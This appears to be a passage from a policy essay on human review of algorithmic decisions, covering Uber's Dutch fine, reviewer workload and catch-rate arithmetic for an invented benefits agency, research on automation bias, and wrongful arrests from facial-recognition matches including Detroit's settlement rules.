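A reviewer's formal authority to overrule an algorithm can mean little if the employer discourages its use. In another Dutch example, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. They can still overrule the algorithm, but they know their employer disapproves. A monthly target for debts would have the same effect on the invented agency's reviewers.

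Organisations also misjudge their own reviews. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved, as Inside Privacy (2026) reports. The employers took part voluntarily, so the findings can't show how common this is among employers generally.

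### Uber's drivers: absent review and token review

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber over driver blocks that, it found, nobody had reviewed before they took effect. Sterling reported that Uber suspended drivers based on automated findings that, for example, they had taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

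Uber has raised several objections, which bear on different questions:

- It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. The authority's finding on fraud concerned temporary blocks, however, and a driver lost her income from Uber as soon as one began. A later review could not make the original block a human decision.
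- It says that it never automated permanent deactivations at all. For drivers with low ratings, this contradicts the authority's finding directly. The names of reviewers and the times of their decisions would go a long way towards settling it.
- It says that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out fraud suspensions, so it can't give the total for 2018 to 2022.
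- It says that it ended the fraud process in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). This may matter for the size of the fine, but not for whether the earlier blocks were lawful.

According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the authority accepted that Uber could have people review these decisions, but the review had to be effective and able to change the outcome, and Uber's did not meet that requirement.

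Uber's appeal was still pending on 8 October, when the European Data Protection Board published its summary, so a court could still reduce or annul the fine. Rijo cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge. Uber is also contesting its Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024.

In an earlier case, drivers whom Uber had deactivated for fraud asked for the data behind the decisions, and Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to make the block permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*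 (2023). Fountain Court (2023) notes that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of its reviews.

The invented agency could make either mistake. If it froze the cleaner's payments as soon as the software flagged her and reviewed the flag a week later, the freeze would take effect before anyone had reviewed it. If Officer 117 approved each file in 75 seconds, the agency would have a signature on every file but might be unable to prove that anyone had considered it.

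### 1,400 hours for 5,000 flags

The invented agency has ten reviewers, who each have 140 hours a month for reviews. Together they have 84,000 minutes, or 16.8 minutes for each of the month's 5,000 flags. If a careful review takes 40 minutes, they can review only 2,100 flags. Reviewing all 5,000 carefully would take 3,333 hours a month, which would require 24 reviewers.

Suppose the ten reviewers spend 16.8 minutes on each of the 5,000 flags. They reject half of the 2,000 wrong flags (1,000) and mistakenly reject 5% of the 3,000 correct ones (150). The agency sends out the other 3,850 as debt notices, of which 1,000, or 26%, are wrong, compared with 40% if there had been no review.

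Now suppose they review only 2,100 randomly chosen flags, but spend 40 minutes on each and stop 90% of the wrong ones. They still cancel 5% of the correct ones. The result depends almost entirely on what the agency does with the flags they don't review.

| Use of the 1,400 hours | Notices sent | Wrong notices | Flags still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 flags for 16.8 minutes | 3,850 | 1,000 (26%) | 0 |
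| 2,100 flags for 40 minutes, the rest sent unreviewed | 4,181 | 1,244 (30%) | 0 |
| 2,100 flags for 40 minutes, the rest held | 1,281 | 84 (7%) | 2,900 |

If the agency sends out the remaining notices unchecked, careful review of some flags therefore produces more wrong notices than quick review of all of them. Under the ICO's draft, the 2,900 unchecked notices would also be solely automated decisions, and the agency would have to meet the legal conditions for them.

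Holding the rest protects claimants, but the queue would grow by 2,900 flags a month and reach 17,400 after six months. The agency can't sustain that growth. It could hire 14 more reviewers, or raise the threshold so the software flags fewer claims, but then it would recover fewer real overpayments. It could also drop some flags without seeking repayment, such as those where the amount is less than a review costs.

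### Which flags to review first

When some flags have to wait, someone must choose the order. Flags that could do the most harm if the agency delayed them or got them wrong belong near the front. If a claimant's payments depend on the result, for example, waiting may hurt her more than a quick decision would.

It also makes sense to start with the cases most likely to contain errors, but the software's score is a poor guide to which those are. Cases just above the threshold of 0.70 are the least certain, but faulty data can produce a wrong result with a higher score. The cleaner scored 0.81 because two months' wages in one entry looked like a large rise in income. Reviewers should therefore look for known faults in the inputs as well as for borderline scores.

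Suppose that 800 of the 5,000 flags involve combined payroll entries and that 640 of those are wrong. A random batch of 800 flags would contain about 320 wrong ones. By taking the combined entries first, the reviewers would see twice as many errors in the same 533 hours. They might need less time, since a short check of the period each entry covers could resolve many of the files.

The agency should still choose some flags at random, perhaps 200 of the 2,100. If reviewers look only where they expect errors, they'll miss the kinds of faults they don't already know about. A random batch also gives the agency a fairer picture of its flags as a whole.

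The agency can use these priorities only to decide who waits, not to justify sending a notice on a flag that nobody has reviewed, however unlikely an error seems. It should also track how long the flags at the end of the queue have been waiting, because a claimant whose flag always ranks low could remain under suspicion for years.

### Why an override rate of 23% reveals so little

An agency can easily count its overrides, the outputs that reviewers change or reject. In the month with 3,850 notices, reviewers rejected 1,150 of 5,000 flags, an override rate of 23%. A manager might take this as proof that the reviewers are using their own judgment.

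But the override rate counts both correct and mistaken rejections. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, was 50% that month. Other teams could have the same override rate but quite different results.

| Team | Wrong flags stopped | Correct flags cancelled | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrong notices among 3,850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels a correct flag | 1,150 | 0 | 23% | 57.5% | 850 (22%) |
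| The invented agency's | 1,000 | 150 | 23% | 50% | 1,000 (26%) |
| Rejects flags at random | 460 | 690 | 23% | 23% | 1,540 (40%) |

The team that rejects at random doesn't make the notices more accurate, since 40% of those it sends are wrong, the same share as among the original flags. Its manager would see the same 23%.

The override rate also changes when the software changes, even if the reviewers work as before. Suppose the agency repairs the payroll fault and only 500 of the next month's 5,000 flags are wrong. The same reviewers would stop 250 of the wrong flags and cancel 225 of the 4,500 correct ones. The override rate would fall to 9.5%, and it would be a mistake to criticize the reviewers for approving too much. A target for overrides would be worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject more flags, right or wrong.

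An override rate of zero over thousands of flags, or a sudden change in the rate, is a good reason to look more closely. But the agency can't use the rate to work out how many errors got through, because nobody has counted the wrong flags that reviewers approved.

### Planting 60 wrong cases

To estimate the catch rate, the agency needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can take 60 old flags that later evidence proved wrong, change the identifying details, and mix the altered files into the ordinary queue. The reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests.

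They catch 30 of the 60, so the estimated catch rate is 50%. With so few cases, chance could have moved the result a good deal. The usual approximation gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 13 percentage points, for a range of about 37% to 63%. At those catch rates, roughly 750 to 1,250 of the 2,000 wrong flags led to wrong notices. With 240 planted cases, the range would narrow to about 44% to 56%.

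The agency should also plant correct flags, because a team that rejects every flag would catch every planted error. If reviewers cancel 3 of 60 planted correct flags, their rate of wrong cancellations is 5%, with a Wilson interval of about 2% to 14%.

With both rates, the agency can estimate *w*, the share of the software's flags that are wrong, which it could not observe directly. The overrides consist of the wrong flags that reviewers caught and the correct ones that they cancelled, so 0.23 = 0.50*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*). Solving this gives *w* = 0.18 / 0.45 = 0.40, which matches the 2,000 wrong flags assumed in the invented example. A real agency would have to quote a wide range, because *w* would be about 56% if the true catch rate were 37%, and about 31% if it were 63%.

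At 16.8 minutes each, the 60 wrong cases take just under 17 hours of the team's 1,400. Most of the difficulty lies in running the test without harming anyone or giving it away:

- The system must stop every planted case before a notice goes out, even if the reviewer approves it, and must leave these cases out of the ordinary override rate.
- A reviewer may try to telephone the employer named in the file. The agency needs someone ready to answer, or it should use only errors that the documents reveal.
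- If the ten reviewers get six wrong cases each, the results can't rank them. For someone who catches three of six, the range runs from about 19% to 81%.
- The planted errors should resemble the real ones in kind and difficulty. If half of them are glaring, such as a payslip in another person's name, the estimate will flatter the team.

That resemblance is the hardest condition to meet. The agency can build the test only from errors that somebody has already found, often because a claimant appealed. Reviewers could be missing nearly all of the errors that nobody has found.

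## How well reviewers catch errors

An agency can use planted cases to learn how well its own reviewers catch errors. Evidence about reviewers in general comes from many experiments and, to a lesser extent, from real offices, and most of it is discouraging.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software, and ten of these concern American risk scores used in criminal courts and child protection. The other seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the software, understand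 how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

Green's first objection is that people can't reliably catch errors. Automation bias leads them to miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Officer 117 made the second kind of error with the cleaner's file. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People who are free to disagree with an algorithm also tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended for release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

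Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and it is useless if it isn't allowed to. The promise also shifts blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial match, their chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

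The invented agency shows why the two objections need separate answers. Its reviewers catch half of the wrong flags, which cuts wrong notices from 2,000 a month to 1,000. That is a poor catch rate, but claimants are better off than they would be with no review. Suppose, though, that the agency would never have used such inaccurate software without the promise of review. The promise then led to 1,000 wrong notices a month that would not otherwise exist. Better reviewers would reduce that number without answering the objection, which is why Green wants agencies to justify a system, and prove that people can oversee it, before they adopt it.

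His first objection probably applies less strongly when reviewers can look up the answer. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't check against any document. In the cleaner's case, her payslips settle the question. A reviewer who looks up the answer should do better than one who has to predict more accurately than a model.

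### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments with professionals, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The researchers trained models to predict these results from personal characteristics. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these people, and earned money according to how well the person they picked in one of those choices had performed.

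About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission team that ran the project, reported that the professionals largely ignored the models' advice. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

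The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with advice from the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with advice from the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits that conclusion, but the reversal on gender doesn't, since it shows that a weak influence on each choice was enough to change the overall result.

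However, the professionals saw only the six characteristics of each applicant that the generic model used, and could not ask for a reference or open a file. The experiment measured how people weigh advice, but it can't show how well they check advice against independent evidence, which is most of a benefits reviewer's work.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who studied selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits one's existing beliefs. In their experiments, participants assessed a teacher and saw a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others learned that it came from a human expert.

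Participants in the first experiment did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In a second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more willing to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. That pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made officials more careful, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

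These results show only that people trusted the machine no more than they trusted an expert, though they are sometimes read as good news about automation bias. The cleaner is no better off if Officer 117 would have approved the debt just as quickly on a colleague's advice. The second experiment also suggests that an agency should compare catch rates between groups of claimants. A team that stops half of all wrong flags might stop 60% of those against one group and 40% of those against another.

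A fair comparison needs an agreed right answer. There is one when the question is whether a cleaner earned more than €1,000 in February, but many questions about fairness have none. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who oversees hiring software. The supplier may define fairness by a statistical measure, whereas EU discrimination law relies more on context and judicial judgement. A recruiter who departs from the software may be wrong by the supplier's measure but right under the law, and nobody can tell whether automation bias affected her without first settling which standard applies.

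### People and AI together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance on tasks that required a decision and raised it on tasks that involved creating something. It also lowered performance where the AI was better than the people, and raised it where the AI wasn't.

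Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to worse outcomes doesn't follow from these results, because they compare people and software working together with whichever does better alone. Suppose people are right in 70% of cases, software in 90%, and the two together in 85%. The pair does worse than the software but much better than the people. If the software rose to 95% and the pair to 88%, the loss from adding people would grow from 5 to 7 percentage points, even though the pair's decisions improved.

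An agency should therefore ask whether its reviewers make better decisions with the software than alone, and whether the two together make better decisions than the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better, on average, than people alone. But the second question is the one that matters for a safeguard, and its average result for decision tasks is bad.

### Approving the steps of an agent

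Most of this research used software that gave a single score or recommendation, but an AI agent may ask its user for permission many times during one task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It cites research in which experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

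The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that using AI agents for a long time weakens the skills that oversight needs. A reviewer who never works out an overpayment herself may lose the ability to notice a wrong one. This idea is plausible and has a long history in research on automation, but the paper reviews other people's studies, many of them about programming or writing, and does not measure how many wrong decisions an official would catch while supervising an agent.

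The workload alone would be a problem for the invented agency. If its agent took 12 steps on each flag and asked for approval at every step, a reviewer with 500 flags a month would face 6,000 requests. At 16.8 minutes per file, she would have 84 seconds to read what the agent had found and decide on each request.

### Sign-off in real offices

Experiments can exaggerate carelessness, since participants have little at stake. The evidence from workplaces is thinner, but it isn't more comforting.

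ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to 100 hours for 300,000 claims. Software had flagged claims for tests that Cigna would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

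Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody went without care because it took place after treatment. That doesn't show that a doctor considered each denial, and a patient can still receive the bill if the insurer won't pay. The reported average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, though some reviews may have taken longer.

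In Poland, employment offices used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group. The override rate doesn't measure how many profiles were wrong, but the software relied on a short questionnaire, and it would be surprising if clerks who met these people found almost nothing to correct. Panoptykon suggested that the clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction, and believed the computer was objective.

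Organisations describe their own checking more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

These figures may be honest, but they don't measure how many errors get caught. Cigna, the Polish employment offices and the invented agency, where an officer signed every debt, could all have answered that they checked. The person who answers the survey for an organisation often doesn't do the reviews, and "significant checking" could mean reading every file or sampling one in fifty. Even a reviewer who answers for herself doesn't know about the errors she missed. The survey shows that most organisations believe they should check outputs, or at least that they should be seen to check them.

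### Five reasons for missing the same error

Automation bias is only one reason reviewers miss errors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) separates failures of the person from failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, and outside pressure such as unreasonable workplace rules. This classification doesn't show how common each failure is, but it is useful because an agency that misidentifies the cause will choose the wrong remedy. Officer 117 could have missed the combined payroll entry for any of these five reasons, and the agency can use planted errors to tell them apart.

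| Possible cause | A test with planted errors |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Allow 40 minutes instead of 16.8 for some of the files |
| Missing information | Show the payslips on the first screen |
| Incentives | Suspend any target for debts raised |
| Fear of blame | Ask for the same reasons and signatures whether a reviewer approves or rejects |
| Software that is usually right | Plant more errors and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed |

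For example, if reviewers catch far more errors when the payslips are on the first screen, training them to resist automation bias would waste money.

Reviewers can have incentives other than pay. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals discussed how they decide. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted.

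Rules that look cautious can make reviewers afraid of blame. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. These requirements may stop arbitrary rejections, but they also draw attention to anyone who disagrees with the software. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a flag is responsible for the mistake, while one who wrongly approves a flag can say that the software recommended it.

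Reviewers also have less reason to stay alert when software is usually right. The invented agency's flags are wrong 40% of the time, so its reviewers have good reason to check them. If the agency improved the software until only 1% of flags were wrong, a reviewer would see about one wrong flag in every 28 hours of work. She could approve every flag without reading it and be right 99% of the time. Agencies also tend to adopt software because it is more accurate than their staff, as Green notes, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

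### Child-protection staff who caught a faulty score

Reviewers sometimes stop the software's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a score estimating how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

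The staff had not spotted the fault in the software, but they had information of their own, including what the caller had said and the family's records, and a wrong score fitted it badly. This gave them a large advantage over the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who had nothing to check the grades against. It also fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combining people with AI improves results where the AI is not the better of the two. The invented agency's reviewers have the same kind of advantage when they open the payslips.

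The case covers a single tool in a single county, and the reviewers caught many errors but not necessarily most of them. It suggests that human review has a good chance of helping if reviewers have evidence that the software lacks, can judge that evidence better than the software, have time to look at it, and face no penalty for disagreeing.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for a stricter rule, that organisations should use human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that kind of case. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. His rule makes sense for an agency deciding whether to buy a system. But for an agency that already runs one, the worst option would be to remove unproven reviewers and leave the software on, which would double the wrong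 notices at the invented agency.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explaining an algorithm's output is the most popular remedy, but it has some of the worst results. In the studies that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of the output. Some made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had no connection with how the algorithm worked. An explanation such as "wages rose by €900" could mislead the cleaner's reviewer because it sounds like a finding about her earnings. A link to the payslip would help more, since the reviewer could use it to prove the software wrong.

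According to Green, training can reduce parts of automation bias but doesn't remove it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment didn't test these proposals.

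Asking reviewers to record a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's suggestion has better support. Green cites two experiments in which this improved the result. In one of them, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) also tried delaying the suggestion. Their measures as a group reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants disliked the measures that worked best. Reviewers with long queues would probably look for ways around them. A delay also gives people time but no task, so an agency that can adopt only one of the two should ask for the reviewer's own judgement.

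Second reviewers are less of a safeguard than they seem. Suppose two people at the invented agency review each flag separately, and either can reject it. If each catches 50% of the wrong flags and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. They also cancel nearly 10% of the correct flags instead of 5%. But the agency has the same 1,400 hours, so each reviewer gets 8.4 minutes per file. If that cuts each person's catch rate to 30%, the pair catches 51%, barely more than one reviewer working alone with the full time. They catch even less if both miss the same errors because the same screen hides the payslips. Research on automation bias has found it in teams as well as individuals.

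Rotating reviewers is still only a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to help reviewers stay attentive, along with deliberate points of friction in the software and practice that maintains people's own skills. Moving reviewers to other work every few weeks might well keep them alert, but it might also mean that nobody stays long enough to notice that combined payroll entries keep causing trouble.

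The invented agency could answer some of these questions itself by planting 240 wrong flags over several months, half on the usual screen and half on one that asks for the reviewer's own figure first. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of the 120 on the usual screen (50%) and 78 of the 120 on the new one (65%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 27, so the new screen probably helps, though perhaps not by much. With only 30 wrong flags on each screen, the same percentages would have been compatible with no improvement.

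Every reviewer should use both screens, or the agency may mistake a difference between reviewers for a difference between screens. The agency should also plant correct flags, as in the earlier test. The 240 wrong files take about 67 hours to review. The agency should repeat the test after six months, in case the benefit fades.

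## Turning a flag or a match into evidence

When a reviewer can't settle a flag from the file, she passes it to a case investigator, who looks for evidence elsewhere. The investigator can't count the software's output as evidence, because the output is what she is testing.

Suppose Officer 117 had escalated the cleaner's flag. An investigator at the invented agency would then take five steps:

1. State the allegation in a form that evidence could disprove. Nobody can disprove "score 0.81", but payslips can disprove "she earned more than €1,000 in February".
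2. Find out which data produced the output, and set aside everything copied from it. Here that is the employer's single entry of €1,800.
3. Look elsewhere, for evidence against the allegation as well as for it. The cleaner's payslips and bank statements show €900 in each of two months.
4. Put the allegation to her, with the figures and dates, and check her answer. She may know that her employer reported January's wages late.
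5. Close the case if nothing independent supports the allegation, and record why.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the investigator asks the employer whether it reported €1,800 in February, the employer will truthfully say yes. A tax database that receives the same payroll data will also show €1,800. Her file then holds three records of the payment, all from one payroll entry. This is circular confirmation, in which the supporting evidence comes from the output itself or from the data behind it.

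She can guard against it by asking whether she would expect to see the same evidence if the flag were wrong. The employer would confirm its report either way, so its confirmation doesn't help her decide whether the flag is right. Asking which months the €1,800 covers would help.

Fraud requires more proof than an overpayment because the investigator has to show that the person knowingly misled the agency. A mismatch between two databases can't show what the person knew, but their claim form, the letters they received and their own account might.

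### From a photograph to a warrant

Police who use face recognition start with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown suspect. The software converts the face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An analyst compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and may choose one as a lead. A detective should then look for other evidence before asking a judge for an arrest warrant. In the United States, the warrant requires probable cause, meaning facts that give reasonable grounds to believe this person committed the crime.

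Facial recognition software can return a list of similar faces even if the culprit isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is innocent. A high score doesn't rule this out. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), a Florida police report stated that software had identified Robert Dillon with 93 percent confidence as a man who tried to lure a child out of a restaurant. A similarity score like this measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that the person is guilty.

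Suppose a database covers 20 million people, and one innocent person in a million looks enough like the probe image to score 93. The search would find about 20 innocent people with that score, plus the culprit if he is in the database. If he is, each of those 21 people would have about a 5% chance of being the culprit.

Detectives have often tried to confirm a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among pictures of other people, called fillers. Dillon's lawsuit, as described in Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error*, explains the flaw in this method. The software picked the candidate out of millions because he looks like the culprit, so he probably resembles the culprit more than the fillers do. A witness who picks the closest face will tend to pick the same man as the software.

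Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. If the police found their suspect through a tip, witnesses might pick him 5% of the time when he is innocent. Being picked would then multiply the odds that he is guilty by 12, raising a 5% chance of guilt to about 39%. But if software chose him because he looks like the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time when he is innocent. Being picked would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising the same 5% chance to about 7%.

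### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifting suspect. They held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* quotes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, as calling this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match.

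According to Williams's lawsuit, the security contractor who then picked him out of a photo lineup had watched the shop's video but had not seen the theft. She was comparing the two images the software had already matched, so she could only repeat its comparison. The lawsuit also alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of his warrant application (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

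The city agreed to pay Williams and change its rules, but did not admit liability. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the payment was $300,000. The agreement is an exhibit to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce it until June 2028.

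| Stage | What Detroit now requires |
|---|---|
| Request | A still image, and a case of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Search | An examiner describes the quality of the probe image, and rejects the request if it is unsuitable |
| Lead | A second examiner and a supervisor agree with the first examiner, and all three sign |
| Lineup | Independent evidence against the suspect comes first; the witness saw the culprit in person; the officer showing the photographs doesn't know which one is the suspect |
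| Arrest or warrant | Independent evidence beyond the match and the lineup, and written approval from two commanding officers |

A shoplifting case like Williams's would no longer qualify for a search. Officers who break the rules commit major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

The lead report must state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If there are four others and the search returned none of them, that counts against the match. Detectives must attach this report to any warrant request, so the judge can see how poor the image was and that the case began with software.

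Detroit police may not put the photograph that the software found into a lineup. That rule alone would achieve little, because police could use another photograph of the same man, whom the software chose for his looks. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such lineups "rigged". The requirement for independent evidence matters more, and the directive gives phone location data and DNA as examples of other ways to investigate.

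Detroit's police department told Michigan Public that it had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). In February 2023, after a face match and a photo lineup, its officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

The settlement also required the department to review arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead, using a log that began in February 2017. The department had to look for independent evidence in each case and tell the prosecutor if there was none. A benefits agency could check its own investigators in much the same way. Suppose the invented agency reviews 100 files in which an investigator confirmed an overpayment, and finds that 18 contain only copies of the payroll data. Some of those 18 debts may be correct, but the agency should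 reopen them all because nobody has tested them.

### Arrests after Detroit changed its rules

The settlement binds only Detroit. Police elsewhere have since arrested people on matches that they apparently did little to check.

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy of treating a match only as a lead, according to his lawsuit. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his case against the detective, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have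 got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling lets the case continue, but no court has yet found the detective liable, and he denies wrongdoing. A district judge's view doesn't bind other courts, though it gives detectives a reason to worry about personal liability.

Dillon's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, lists evidence that could have cleared him. The suspect was collecting food ordered in advance, so the restaurant may have had a name and payment details. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer, while Dillon lived some 300 miles away. The investigator checked licence plate cameras, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the town within 48 hours of the incident. The complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that the investigator omitted important evidence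 in Dillon's favour from the warrant application. Dillon denied involvement in December 2023, and police arrested him the following August. These are one side's allegations, but nearly all concern checks a detective could have finished in those eight months.

The arrest of Angela Lipps in July 2025 appears to be the latest documented arrest of this kind. She spent six months in jail over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, roughly 1,200 miles from her home in Tennessee, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Her complaint alleges that a Fargo detective relied on the facial recognition match without corroborating it. The software belonged to the police in neighbouring West Fargo, whose policy, according to the complaint, forbids officers to rely on a match alone. When one force passes a match to another, the receiving officers may not apply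 such a rule. Detroit requires outside agencies to sign an agreement and acknowledge in writing that a match doesn't identify anyone.

Common Dreams counts at least 15 wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen. Both counts include only known cases, so they miss people who never learned that software had picked them out. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many arrests follow a match.

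### Two people looking at the same faces

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically.

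A large exception lets EU or national law lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it treats two checks as disproportionate. These are the uses where a false match is most likely to lead to someone losing their liberty. The rule has the same postponed start date, December 2027.

Two careful people will catch some false matches that one would have let through. But they compare the same two faces, so both may wrongly match an innocent man who resembles the culprit. Detroit requires three people to agree on a lead, and still doesn't let its detectives make an arrest based on that lead alone.

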